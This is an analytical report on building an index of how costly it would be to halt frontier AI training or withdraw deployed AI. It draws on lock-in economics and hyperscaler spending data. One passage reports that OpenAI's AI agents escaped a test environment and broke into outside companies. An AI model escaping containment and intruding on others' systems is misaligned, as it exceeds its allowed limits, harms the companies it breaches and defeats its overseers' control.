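# Designing a composite index of AI entrenchment from public data

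## What the index is for

An index of AI entrenchment would combine public figures on investment, revenue and use into a single score. The score would track how hard it would be, economically and politically, to stop frontier AI development or remove the systems already in use if a government gave the order now. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta compete to build. No established index of AI entrenchment exists.

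The question has become practical because stopping, or at least slowing, AI development became a mainstream proposal during 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a bill that would pause the most advanced development. Neither initiative has stopped any development so far, but both raise the questions of how disruptive a stop would be and whether it is becoming more so.

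### Halting and withdrawing

"Stopping AI" can mean two different things, and people often confuse them. A developer first trains a model by processing huge quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The developer then runs the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. A frontier halt stops the training of more capable models while existing models stay in use. A withdrawal switches off or removes AI systems that people and organisations already use.

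The most detailed plan for a frontier halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training either again would be illegal, though people could keep using both. Inspectors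 would have access to the large data centres to check that the chips there were running existing models and not training new ones.

The US government and OpenAI have already taken small versions of these two measures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This was a withdrawal for those users. A few weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause was a frontier halt that a single firm made on its own initiative.

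The difference matters for an index because the two measures hurt different people. A law firm that drafts contracts with a current model would notice little on the first day of a frontier halt, but a withdrawal would disrupt its work immediately. The immediate losers from a halt would be those who had financed data centres in the expectation of better models, and shareholders who had paid for growth that depends on those models. The share of employees who use AI every day is therefore a better indicator of the harm from a withdrawal than of the harm from a halt, while spending on new data centres is a better indicator of the harm from a halt. A score that combined the two indicators would be hard to interpret if the index didn't disclose this.

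A halt could become a withdrawal. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if inspectors could not reliably tell training from inference, governments might have to power the chips down altogether. Some milder proposals call for neither. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take longer making each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that it is, and he says explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

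### The claim that delay makes halting harder

The index is based on a claim made by many supporters of a halt, that the longer the world waits, the more money and daily work depend on AI and the harder it becomes to stop. This closely resembles what economists call lock-in.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against postponing a pause until AI matches skilled humans at most jobs. By then, he says, AI will be so valuable that the temptation to continue will be intense and industry lobbyists will fight a pause hard. Barnett adds that investors have already committed large sums on the assumption that progress will continue, and that the visible losses from restraint grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and private life. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to "the AI narrative" and that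 a record one-third of American wealth was in the same shares.

Those figures only partly support the claim. They show how much wealth is exposed to news about AI, not how much a frontier halt would destroy, since the companies would keep their existing models and other businesses. The word "record" suggests that exposure has been rising. The claim is plausible, but nobody in this debate has yet shown, with measurements over time, that the cost of halting has risen along with exposure.

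Some arguments for acting soon also have nothing to do with dependence. Dickens worries that once AI can do AI research, a small hidden team could do work that used to require a large laboratory, which would make a ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and the chip supply chain to loosen the longer an agreement takes. These are reasons to think a later halt would be less effective, even if it cost no more. Figures on investment, revenue and use would capture almost none of this.

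### Why a later halt might be easier

Dickens himself gives the main counter-argument. The public dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts to take people's jobs, and the resulting political will could outweigh the economic incentive to continue. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that people anchor too heavily on the present political climate, and that political will might change dramatically as evidence of danger accumulates and AI directly affects more people's lives. On this view, the spread of AI may make a halt politically easier even as it raises the economic cost, so a halt could become harder or easier overall.

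Some evidence favours this reading. Public opinion was already sympathetic in 2025, when 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, according to polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, investment stood at what Axios called the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. If money alone decided the matter, support for slowing down should have been shrinking inside the companies with most to lose, but it grew, partly because of the OpenAI breach. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that several leading executives agreed by September that a coordinated slowdown was needed, though others bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. I would not rely too heavily on this evidence, because signing a statement or answering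 a pollster takes little effort, and neither shows what anyone would give up.

Visible harm could have a stronger effect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) plans for this case in a scenario called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial damage, then try to stop it in an emergency. Such a halt might be politically easy but come too late to be of much use.

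A financial crash is another route. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who wrote *After the AI Crash* (2026), sees a collapse in AI investment as an opening for policy. His interview with Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* was about reforming the technology sector in general, which is a smaller step than halting training. But the same opening would exist for a halt, because companies that have just lost much of their value have less to spend on lobbying, and a government that halts training after a crash cannot be blamed for causing it.

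*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), which opposes a pause, describes the same fragility. It argues that AI investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up and progress is hard to restart. If that is right, heavy investment is poor evidence of permanence, because the boom would be easy to stop, though expensive, and harder to restart.

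Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So a halt may have become both more disruptive and more worthwhile over the same three years. An entrenchment index measures only the disruption, so a rising score would not by itself show that an earlier halt would have been wiser.

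### Indexes, indicators and signals

A composite index combines several measurements into a single score by a stated rule. In the decathlon, for example, officials use a fixed table to convert times and distances from ten events into points, then add them up, so a good enough jump can make up for a slow race. An important design question is whether an entrenchment index should also let strength in one area offset weakness in another.

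Each measurement that feeds the score is an indicator. A patient's temperature is an indicator of illness; for AI, one indicator might be how much the largest cloud companies spend on data centres and chips each quarter. An indicator stands in for something nobody can observe directly, and it can mislead. People run temperatures for many reasons, and cloud companies also build data centres for customers who don't use AI.

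Some indicators of dependence on AI are leading signals, which change before dependence does, and others are lagging signals, which record dependence that already exists. A signed contract for a data centre is a leading signal because it comes years before anyone relies on the computing power the centre will supply. Revenue and daily use at work are lagging signals. Data-centre contracts can fall through, so an index that used only leading signals would count dependence that may never form. Using only lagging signals would register dependence only after it had formed.

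### Who would use it, and for what

Legislators are the most obvious users. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the Sanders and Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Legislators voting on it, or on a successor in two years, would want to know what losses the pause would cause and who would bear them.

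Treaty negotiators must also decide how long an agreement should last. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), most proposed agreements are meant to end eventually, because broad limits on AI forgo its benefits. Negotiators could use the index to judge how much each year of restraint would burden the signatories. Campaigners could use it to decide whether to press for an immediate halt or prepare for a time when the public is more receptive. Researchers could use a consistent series to test whether halting AI gets harder over time.

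Most of these users have to decide whether to halt now or wait for better evidence. An invented example, not taken from any published method, shows how the index would bear on that decision. Suppose that a halt today would cost 100 units, and that in two years a government will know whether it needs one, with even odds either way. The expected cost of waiting is then half of whatever a halt would cost in two years. If that cost has risen to 150, waiting costs 75 on average, which is less than halting today. If it has risen to 250, waiting costs 125 on average, which is more. In general, if the chance that a halt proves necessary is p, waiting costs less on average only if the cost of a halt grows by a factor of less than 1/p. At even odds, the cost can double before waiting loses its advantage, while at 90% a rise of about 11% is enough.

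The calculation leaves out any harm that AI does in the meantime, which counts against waiting, but a crash or a public backlash could make the later cost lower than today's. Even so, the calculation shows that the growth of entrenchment matters more to this decision than its level on a given day. This is a demanding standard for the index, because a user would need to know roughly how much costs had grown, not just that the score had gone up.

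The index could not show whether AI had become dangerous enough to justify a halt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and economic data settle none of those. The index would also miss some of the harms of a halt. At a conference panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Whether or not Hodak is right, a loss of liberty would not appear in figures on spending and sales.

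Anyone building the index therefore has to decide what to measure, how to combine measurements with different units and timing, and whether any score could credibly mark a point of no return, after which a halt is no longer possible, affordable or sufficient.

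## Defining entrenchment as the cost of stopping

Entrenchment is the cost of a frontier halt or a withdrawal. That cost is the difference between a future in which a government's order takes effect now and one in which no government gives the order. Only one of these futures will happen, so measuring the cost requires estimating the other.

The cost of stopping depends on the details of the order to stop. A one-month halt would cost data-centre owners little, while a permanent one might ruin some of them. Two years' notice would give firms time to rehire staff and cancel construction. An order that bound only American companies would send their customers to Chinese models, so the companies would lose a great deal and the customers much less. To make scores comparable from year to year, an index would have to use the same reference order each time. A reasonable choice is an order that binds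 every country, takes effect at once and lasts five years. The five-year length is arbitrary, and a longer one would raise the score.

The definition counts only the loss of things people already have or have committed to, so it leaves out the benefits of models that nobody has yet built or spent money on. If a future model would have found a cure for a disease, a halt that prevents it causes a real loss, which a government should weigh. But a halt in 2015 would have forfeited the same cure, so this loss doesn't show whether dependence has grown since then.

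### How it differs from adoption, capability, readiness and market size

Adoption is the number of people or organisations that use a technology. Suppose that every office worker in a country uses an AI feature that suggests short replies to emails. Adoption is total, but if the feature vanished, people would simply type their own replies. Suppose also that an electricity company uses an AI system only to restart its network after a blackout, so the system runs for a few hours in most years, and that the engineers who could do this by hand have retired. The system would barely show up in a survey of AI use, but removing it could leave a city dark for days. The cases differ in what people would fall back on and how long they would need to rebuild that fallback.

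A model's capability, or what it can do, does not determine how entrenched it is. The most capable model in the world has no entrenchment on the day its developer finishes it, because nobody relies on it yet, while a mediocre fraud detector built into every bank's payment system might take years to remove. Readiness is how well a country's networks, skills and laws prepare it to adopt AI, and it can be high even where nobody has adopted any. It may even reduce entrenchment, since a workforce that changes tools easily can also change back.

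Market size can understate or overstate entrenchment. A free model that hospitals build into their record systems earns its developer nothing but would be hard to remove. Advertisers could easily give up AI-generated pictures, however large the market, if stock photographs served nearly as well. All four quantities probably tend to rise with entrenchment, so an index can use them as indicators, but only alongside evidence about the alternatives.

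### Increasing returns

The best-known account of how people get stuck with a technology concerns the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the keyboard layout to around 1873, when its inventor and then the mechanics at Remington rearranged the letters, largely to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with this layout, and rival designs that avoided jamming were on sale. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

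David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's layout. A machine was worth more to employers if trained typists knew its layout, and learning the layout was worth more to typists if many employers owned the machine, so each new user lowered the cost for the next. Retraining typists was also expensive, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to what typists already knew.

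An index should measure the cost of retraining people separately from the cost of converting equipment, because the two can move in opposite directions. A company may find it easier every year to switch AI suppliers while its staff forget how to work without AI. An index that tracked only the ease of switching suppliers would show lock-in falling while dependence on AI grew.

The keyboard story also illustrates why a technology's persistence is weak evidence that leaving it would cost much. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on the faster Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, switching was cheap. QWERTY survived partly because few employers would pay to teach a skill that a typist could take to another firm. In a later reply to critics, David accepted that judging the economic importance of such episodes requires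 difficult assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the same mechanism into a mathematical model, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, half of them with a natural preference for A and half for B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are:

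- from A: a + r × (number who have already chosen A)
- from B: b + r × (number who have already chosen B)

Here a is larger than b, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. Once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r, every later adopter chooses B, even those who prefer A, so the lead can only grow.

Suppose, for example, that an A-lover's natural preference for A is worth 10 and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. When B leads by 11 adopters, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to win the next A-lover back. After another hundred people have chosen B, the subsidy has to be just over 101. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in. An index built on this theory would track the payment needed to make the next user choose differently and how fast that payment was rising.

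The model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, adoption makes a technology more attractive. Arthur shows that when adoption makes a technology less attractive, as with hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out, technologies share the market and small policy changes still work. AI may have some of both properties, since products improve with use but new data centres compete for chips and electricity.

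A government order also differs from a subsidy. Arthur gives the example of an island where everyone drives on the same side of the road. A modest payment would not persuade one driver to change sides alone, but an authority could move everybody together. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) likewise argue that escaping lock-in takes some force beyond the market and the technology itself. An index should therefore measure the loss when everyone stops at once, which may be far smaller than the loss to one firm that stops while its competitors carry on. But organising a joint move also has costs. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject, notes that railways rarely change their gauge unless neighbouring lines do too, which adds the cost of coordination to that of moving the rails.

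### Control, momentum and institutions

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that regulators can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. Change became hard because technologies grow to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many.

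Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct quickly and at little expense. An index should therefore measure time separately from expense, by estimating how many months would pass between an order to stop using AI and the day the last dependent service worked without it. It should also estimate how many other systems would have to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws a further implication, that many small units leave more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The share of computing power in the biggest data centres would be a rough indicator of how much AI relies on such large units.

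Croy objects that nobody can estimate these costs in a technology's early days, when Collingridge's advice would be most useful. This is a good objection, and it also applies to an entrenchment index. It has less force now that companies publish their spending and surveys record who uses AI. But the data have improved because AI has spread, so the index becomes more reliable as AI becomes more expensive to control.

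Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called this resistance to change "momentum". *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his 1983 account of a mass of machines, companies, agencies and schools with "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted investment banks, regulators and public opinion, as well as turbines, as parts of the electricity system.

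The metaphor is helpful because it separates mass from velocity, which here correspond to a system's size and its rate of growth. A frontier halt mainly affects growth, while a withdrawal has to contend with size, so an index should measure the two separately. Momentum can also be lost. Sovacool and colleagues describe mature systems that stagnated and declined, among them American electric streetcars and British coal, although Hughes thought it took something as large as a war to disrupt momentum. The scoring rule must therefore let entrenchment fall as well as rise.

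Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended these ideas to politics to explain why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels when cleaner methods were available. He describes a loop in electricity supply. A government approves new power stations, the larger system makes electricity cheaper and more reliable, people buy more appliances, and officials approve more power stations to meet the demand. Unions, engineering departments and trade associations grow up around the loop and gain a stake in it. Early American lobbying for roads involved associations of cement makers, rubber producers and paving-brick manufacturers as well as motorists.

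Unruh observes that governments tend to support a technological system rather than any one firm in it. The United States, for example, sued General Motors under antitrust law while still building the roads that General Motors needed. So official hostility to a particular AI company is poor evidence that AI as a whole is easy to stop. Unruh also notes that the losses from climate policy would fall on a few industries with the money and organisation to resist, while the benefits would be spread across the world. An index should therefore record how concentrated the losses from a halt would be, along with lobbying, jobs and military contracts.

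Opposition is only part of the political difficulty. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists technical competence, administrative capacity and legal authority alongside political support as things a government needs to control a risk. A government without legal authority to inspect data centres would struggle to carry out a halt even if nobody lobbied against it.

### How Erickson and colleagues priced carbon lock-in

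Unruh did not try to quantify lock-in and thought formal models of it were at too early a stage. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) quantifies it for power stations, vehicles, boilers and other equipment that burns fossil fuel. It is the closest precedent for an index of AI entrenchment because one of its measures is the price of undoing a commitment.

They began with the equipment's lifetime, since owners seldom need to replace long-lived equipment. Coal power plants last 45 years on average. To measure scale, they compared the equipment that would be added between 2015 and 2030 under two International Energy Agency scenarios, one continuing existing trends and one consistent with limiting global warming to two degrees. If a country would build two identical coal plants a year in the first scenario but only one in the second, it commits to one extra plant's lifetime emissions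 every year. The worldwide excess came to about 270 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, including 200 billion from coal plants, 25 billion from gas plants and 14 billion from conventional passenger cars.

The third measure is the carbon price needed to retire the equipment early. Someone who owns a working coal plant has already paid for it, so the relevant comparison is between the cost of running the plant and the full cost, construction included, of a replacement such as a wind farm. A charge on carbon makes the old plant dearer to run, and at some level the two costs are equal. For a replacement that emits nothing, a simplified version of the calculation is:

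breakeven carbon price = (full cost of replacement − running cost of old plant) / emissions of old plant

All three quantities are per unit of electricity. As an invented example, if wind power costs $70 per megawatt-hour and a coal plant costs $40 to run and emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour, the breakeven price is $30 a tonne. Erickson and colleagues also estimated about $30 for coal, along with $20 for gas and more than $1,000 for passenger cars. They spread construction costs over time with a 10% discount rate and allowed for replacements to get cheaper, so they compared a coal plant with a 40-year life to the expected cost of wind power 20 years later.

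Their last measure was a proxy for the institutions that Unruh described. They divided a technology's projected 2030 market share under existing trends by its share on the low-carbon path. For coal, this was 44% divided by 23%, or 1.9. They had considered research spending, campaign contributions and jobs, but wanted a simple measure that would work worldwide. The measure is crude because they assumed, without checking, that political support grows with market share.

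Erickson and colleagues kept the four measures separate instead of merging them into one score. Their main chart plots lifetime against breakeven price and uses the size and shade of each bubble for the other two measures. This is useful for comparing cars with coal plants. Cars are extremely expensive to retire early but wear out fairly soon, so a government could stop new sales and wait. Coal plants are much cheaper to retire early, but without intervention they run for decades. An average might give the two similar scores and hide that they call for different policies.

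The breakeven price also works well for measuring the cost of giving up AI. Suppose a law firm pays $2 to have a model check a contract and would pay a paralegal $50 for the same work. An extra charge of $48 per contract for using the model would make the firm indifferent between the two. If the firm has dismissed its paralegals, the cost of hiring and training new ones raises the breakeven charge. For consumers, the equivalent is the amount of money a person would accept to go without generative AI.

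The measure of excess emissions does not adapt well to AI, because it needs an agreed safe path to compare with. Climate policy has one in the two-degree target, but AI policy has nothing as widely accepted. Erickson and colleagues caution that, even with that target, their results depend heavily on the scenarios they compared.

### The three parts of the cost

The cost of stopping AI divides into asset losses (A), disrupted operations (D) and political resistance (P). Written as a sum, which is an illustration and not a published method, entrenchment is:

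E(halt) = A(halt) + D(halt) + P(halt)

E(withdrawal) = A(withdrawal) + D(withdrawal) + P(withdrawal)

| Part | Frontier halt | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Asset losses | Fall in the value of data centres and chips when they can run only existing models | Fall in the value of the same assets when they can do only work unrelated to AI |
| Disrupted operations | Idle research teams and suppliers; products that firms designed for a model that will not arrive | Work that people must do by hand or with older software; rehiring, retraining and mistakes during the change |
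| Political resistance | Lawsuits, lobbying and enforcement, mostly involving developers and investors | The same, plus opposition and evasion by ordinary users |

The same change can affect the cost of a halt and the cost of a withdrawal differently, as made-up figures show. Suppose a halt costs 60 in assets, 10 in disruption and 30 in resistance, for a total of 100, and a withdrawal costs 90, 200 and 110, for a total of 400. If the disruption from a withdrawal doubles because businesses come to rely more on existing models, and nothing else changes, the cost of a withdrawal rises to 600 and the cost of a halt stays at 100. If asset losses double instead, the cost of a halt rises by 60% and the cost of a withdrawal by 22.5%.

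Disruption should be net of what users pay, and asset losses net of running costs, to avoid counting the same loss twice. The law firm above saves $48 on each contract by paying $2 for the model instead of $50 for a paralegal. If the model costs its supplier 50 cents to run, the supplier makes $1.50, so a withdrawal costs the two of them $49.50 per contract. Counting the supplier's $2 of revenue as an asset loss and the full $50 paralegal bill as disruption would give $52.

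Political resistance is the hardest part to express in money. Lawyers, inspectors and months of delay have a price, but a legislature may lack the votes for a halt no matter how much anyone spends. Compensation for owners does not belong in the sum because it transfers a loss from shareholders to taxpayers without increasing it. The most honest approach would be to publish A + D as an amount of money and report P separately, much as Erickson and colleagues did with their institutional measure, until someone can justify a way to convert P into money.

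### Whether money already spent should count

An economist might object that much of the investment behind these asset losses is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. Companies have already paid builders and chip makers for last year's capital expenditure on data centres, and they will not get that money back whether training continues or stops, so a rational decision about the future should ignore it.

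The objection is correct about the cost to society. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build. Its future services will be worth $9 billion after running costs if development continues, but $6 billion if it can run only existing models. A halt would therefore cost society $3 billion. That figure would be the same if the building had cost $20 billion, so an index that added up past spending would not measure the cost of stopping.

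Past spending still matters because of the assets it leaves behind. Coal plants are hard to displace because they are cheap to run once built. Erickson and colleagues' breakeven price reflects this but excludes what the plant originally cost. A finished data centre has the same advantage over any alternative that has yet to be built.

Past spending also influences behaviour. Hughes found that the inventor Elmer Sperry rarely met a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line it had invested heavily in, and Sperry often had to set up new firms to make his devices. In a *Q&A* on Erickson and colleagues' work, Davis (2015) writes that more investment in long-lived fossil-fuel equipment means stronger institutions and greater resistance to change. Owners who stand to lose will lobby whether or not their losses are also losses to society. An estimate of political resistance should therefore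 include private losses, even where they do not belong in A or D.

Debt can also raise the cost of stopping. Suppose the owner of the data centre had borrowed $8 billion to build it. When its value falls from $9 billion to $6 billion, the owner loses its remaining $1 billion stake and the lender loses the other $2 billion. The total loss is still $3 billion, the same as without debt. But if the lender then fails, or stops lending to sound businesses that have nothing to do with AI, the halt does damage that it would not have done if the owner had paid in cash. Unruh cites an estimate that American companies financed nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings. If the AI industry did the same, shareholders would bear most of the losses. Capital spending figures alone don't show how the spending was financed, so an index should also record how much of the money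 was borrowed and from whom.

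## Leading signals: capital committed before it is used

The earliest public evidence of growing dependence on AI is in company accounts. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. All five are listed in the United States and must publish accounts every quarter. The item in those accounts most directly related to AI is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

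### How a plan becomes dependence

Before a data centre serves any customers, its owner announces a budget, signs contracts for chips and electricity, borrows money and starts building. These steps appear in public records. The delays and ease of cancelling in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has published a standard way to grade these signals.

| Signal | How it becomes dependence | Usual delay | How easily a company can cancel |
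|---|---|---|---|
| Announced spending plans | Suppliers and investors prepare for the spending, which then turns into orders | Up to a year | Very easily, at the next earnings call |
| Capex | Chips and buildings start to serve customers | Weeks to months for chips, longer for buildings | Not at all once it has paid, though it can cut the next quarter's spending |
| Purchase and cloud commitments | Buyers owe payment and sellers build to meet the order | One to five years or more | Depends on the contract, often at a high cost |
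| Leases that have not begun | The tenant owes rent once the building opens | Two or three years | With difficulty, because the landlord has borrowed against the rent |
| Bond issues | The money pays for construction, and lenders acquire a stake in the outcome | Months until the company spends it | It can stop borrowing but must still repay |
| Data centres under construction | Customers move work onto the new capacity | Months to a few years | It can stop building and lose part of the work done |
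| Power contracts | Suppliers build generators and grid connections | Several years | Fairly easily if other customers want the electricity |

Announced spending plans are the least binding form of commitment. In January 2026 the four companies in Fitzgerald's count expected to spend a little over $640 billion during the year, including an estimate for Microsoft. By July the total had risen to $720–745 billion. In October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion plan, for example, covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

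Capex is firmer evidence because the company has already paid. Chips are put to use soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use, and the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. But chips also age quickly. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. At Microsoft, short-lived assets such as processors made up about 75% of capex, up from half the year before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results.

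With these lifetimes, AI hardware is more like the cars in Erickson and colleagues' study of carbon lock-in than the long-lived coal plants. If companies stopped buying chips, most of the existing stock would wear out within a few years. A five-year halt to frontier work would last for most of the working life of a server bought just before it, so the owner could not simply wait for the halt to end.

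Purchase commitments extend much further ahead. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about four and a half years of capex at its third-quarter rate, although the total includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers.

Cloud companies report the matching promises from their own customers as a backlog. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Oracle Q1 FY2027*, 2026), Alphabet's was $567.7 billion (Rijo), and that of Amazon's cloud business was $578 billion (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call). Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months and the rest later, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's earnings call.

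Adding these figures would count some commitments more than once, because the hyperscalers are each other's customers. Amazon (2026) lists Meta and Oracle among the companies that signed new cloud agreements with it. If Meta promised to rent $10 billion of computing power from Amazon, the same $10 billion could appear in Meta's commitments, in Amazon's backlog and, once Amazon bought the chips, in Amazon's capex. The safest rule is to count each project once, at the latest stage it has reached.

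The size of a contract is also a poor guide to the loss from ending it. Suppose a company has agreed to buy $10 billion of electricity that would fetch $8 billion from anyone else. If it no longer needs the power and resells it, it loses $2 billion. If the supplier instead cancels the contract for a $1 billion fee and resells the power itself, each of them loses $1 billion, so the total loss is still $2 billion. Cancellation terms therefore mostly determine who would resist a halt, and the cost of the halt depends on what the goods are worth in their next-best use. Cancelling an order for chips that haven't been made yet costs less still, because the factory can make something else.

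Leases can keep very large projects out of capex figures for years. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has agreed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Outside investors are financing the other $33 billion or so. Alphabet has $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not begun. An index that counted leases only once rent started would miss the period in which the landlords borrow and build.

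Bond issues show how far companies expect to rely on borrowing to build data centres. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A company can spend borrowed money on almost anything, so a bond issue is weaker evidence of a future data centre than a signed lease, though it is better evidence of who would lose money if the data centre failed.

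Construction is closer to actual use, but it can run late. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in the quarter to August, almost three times the previous quarter's total, and had finished six of the eight buildings on its Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Oracle's planned site in New Mexico still needed an air-quality permit. *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a gas pipeline meant to supply the site had fallen behind schedule. Oracle said it saw no sign of delay to the project itself. The index should therefore give announced megawatts less weight than finished ones.

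Power is a useful unit because companies disclose it even when they keep their chip purchases secret. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If development stopped, a factory or a town could use the grid electricity that a data centre no longer needed. Generators at a remote site with no grid connection would be harder to reuse, so the index should record them separately.

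### Epoch AI's comparison of capex and cash flow

Epoch AI has separately analysed whether the hyperscalers can pay for all this themselves, by comparing two figures from their filings with the US financial regulator. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment, and cash capex is what it pays for property and equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex. When it is negative, a company has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

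The researchers fitted constant growth rates to the five companies' combined quarterly capex and operating cash flow from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero.

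A simplified formula, which is an illustration and not Epoch AI's own method, shows how this date depends on the inputs. Let R be operating cash flow divided by capex today. Then:

years until the lines cross = ln(R) / ln(1.70 / 1.23)

If cash flow is 20% above capex (R = 1.2), capex catches up in about seven months. If cash flow turns out to be 10% higher than that, capex takes another three and a half months to catch up. Small choices about the data can therefore move the crossing date by three months or more.

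Epoch AI reports the same sensitivity. Starting the cash-flow trend at different points between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2023 puts the crossing anywhere from roughly the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year, and adjusting for this seasonal pattern delays the crossing by about a quarter. The trends are also simple extrapolations, so they don't account for the possibility that new data centres will earn enough to speed up cash-flow growth, as the companies say they will.

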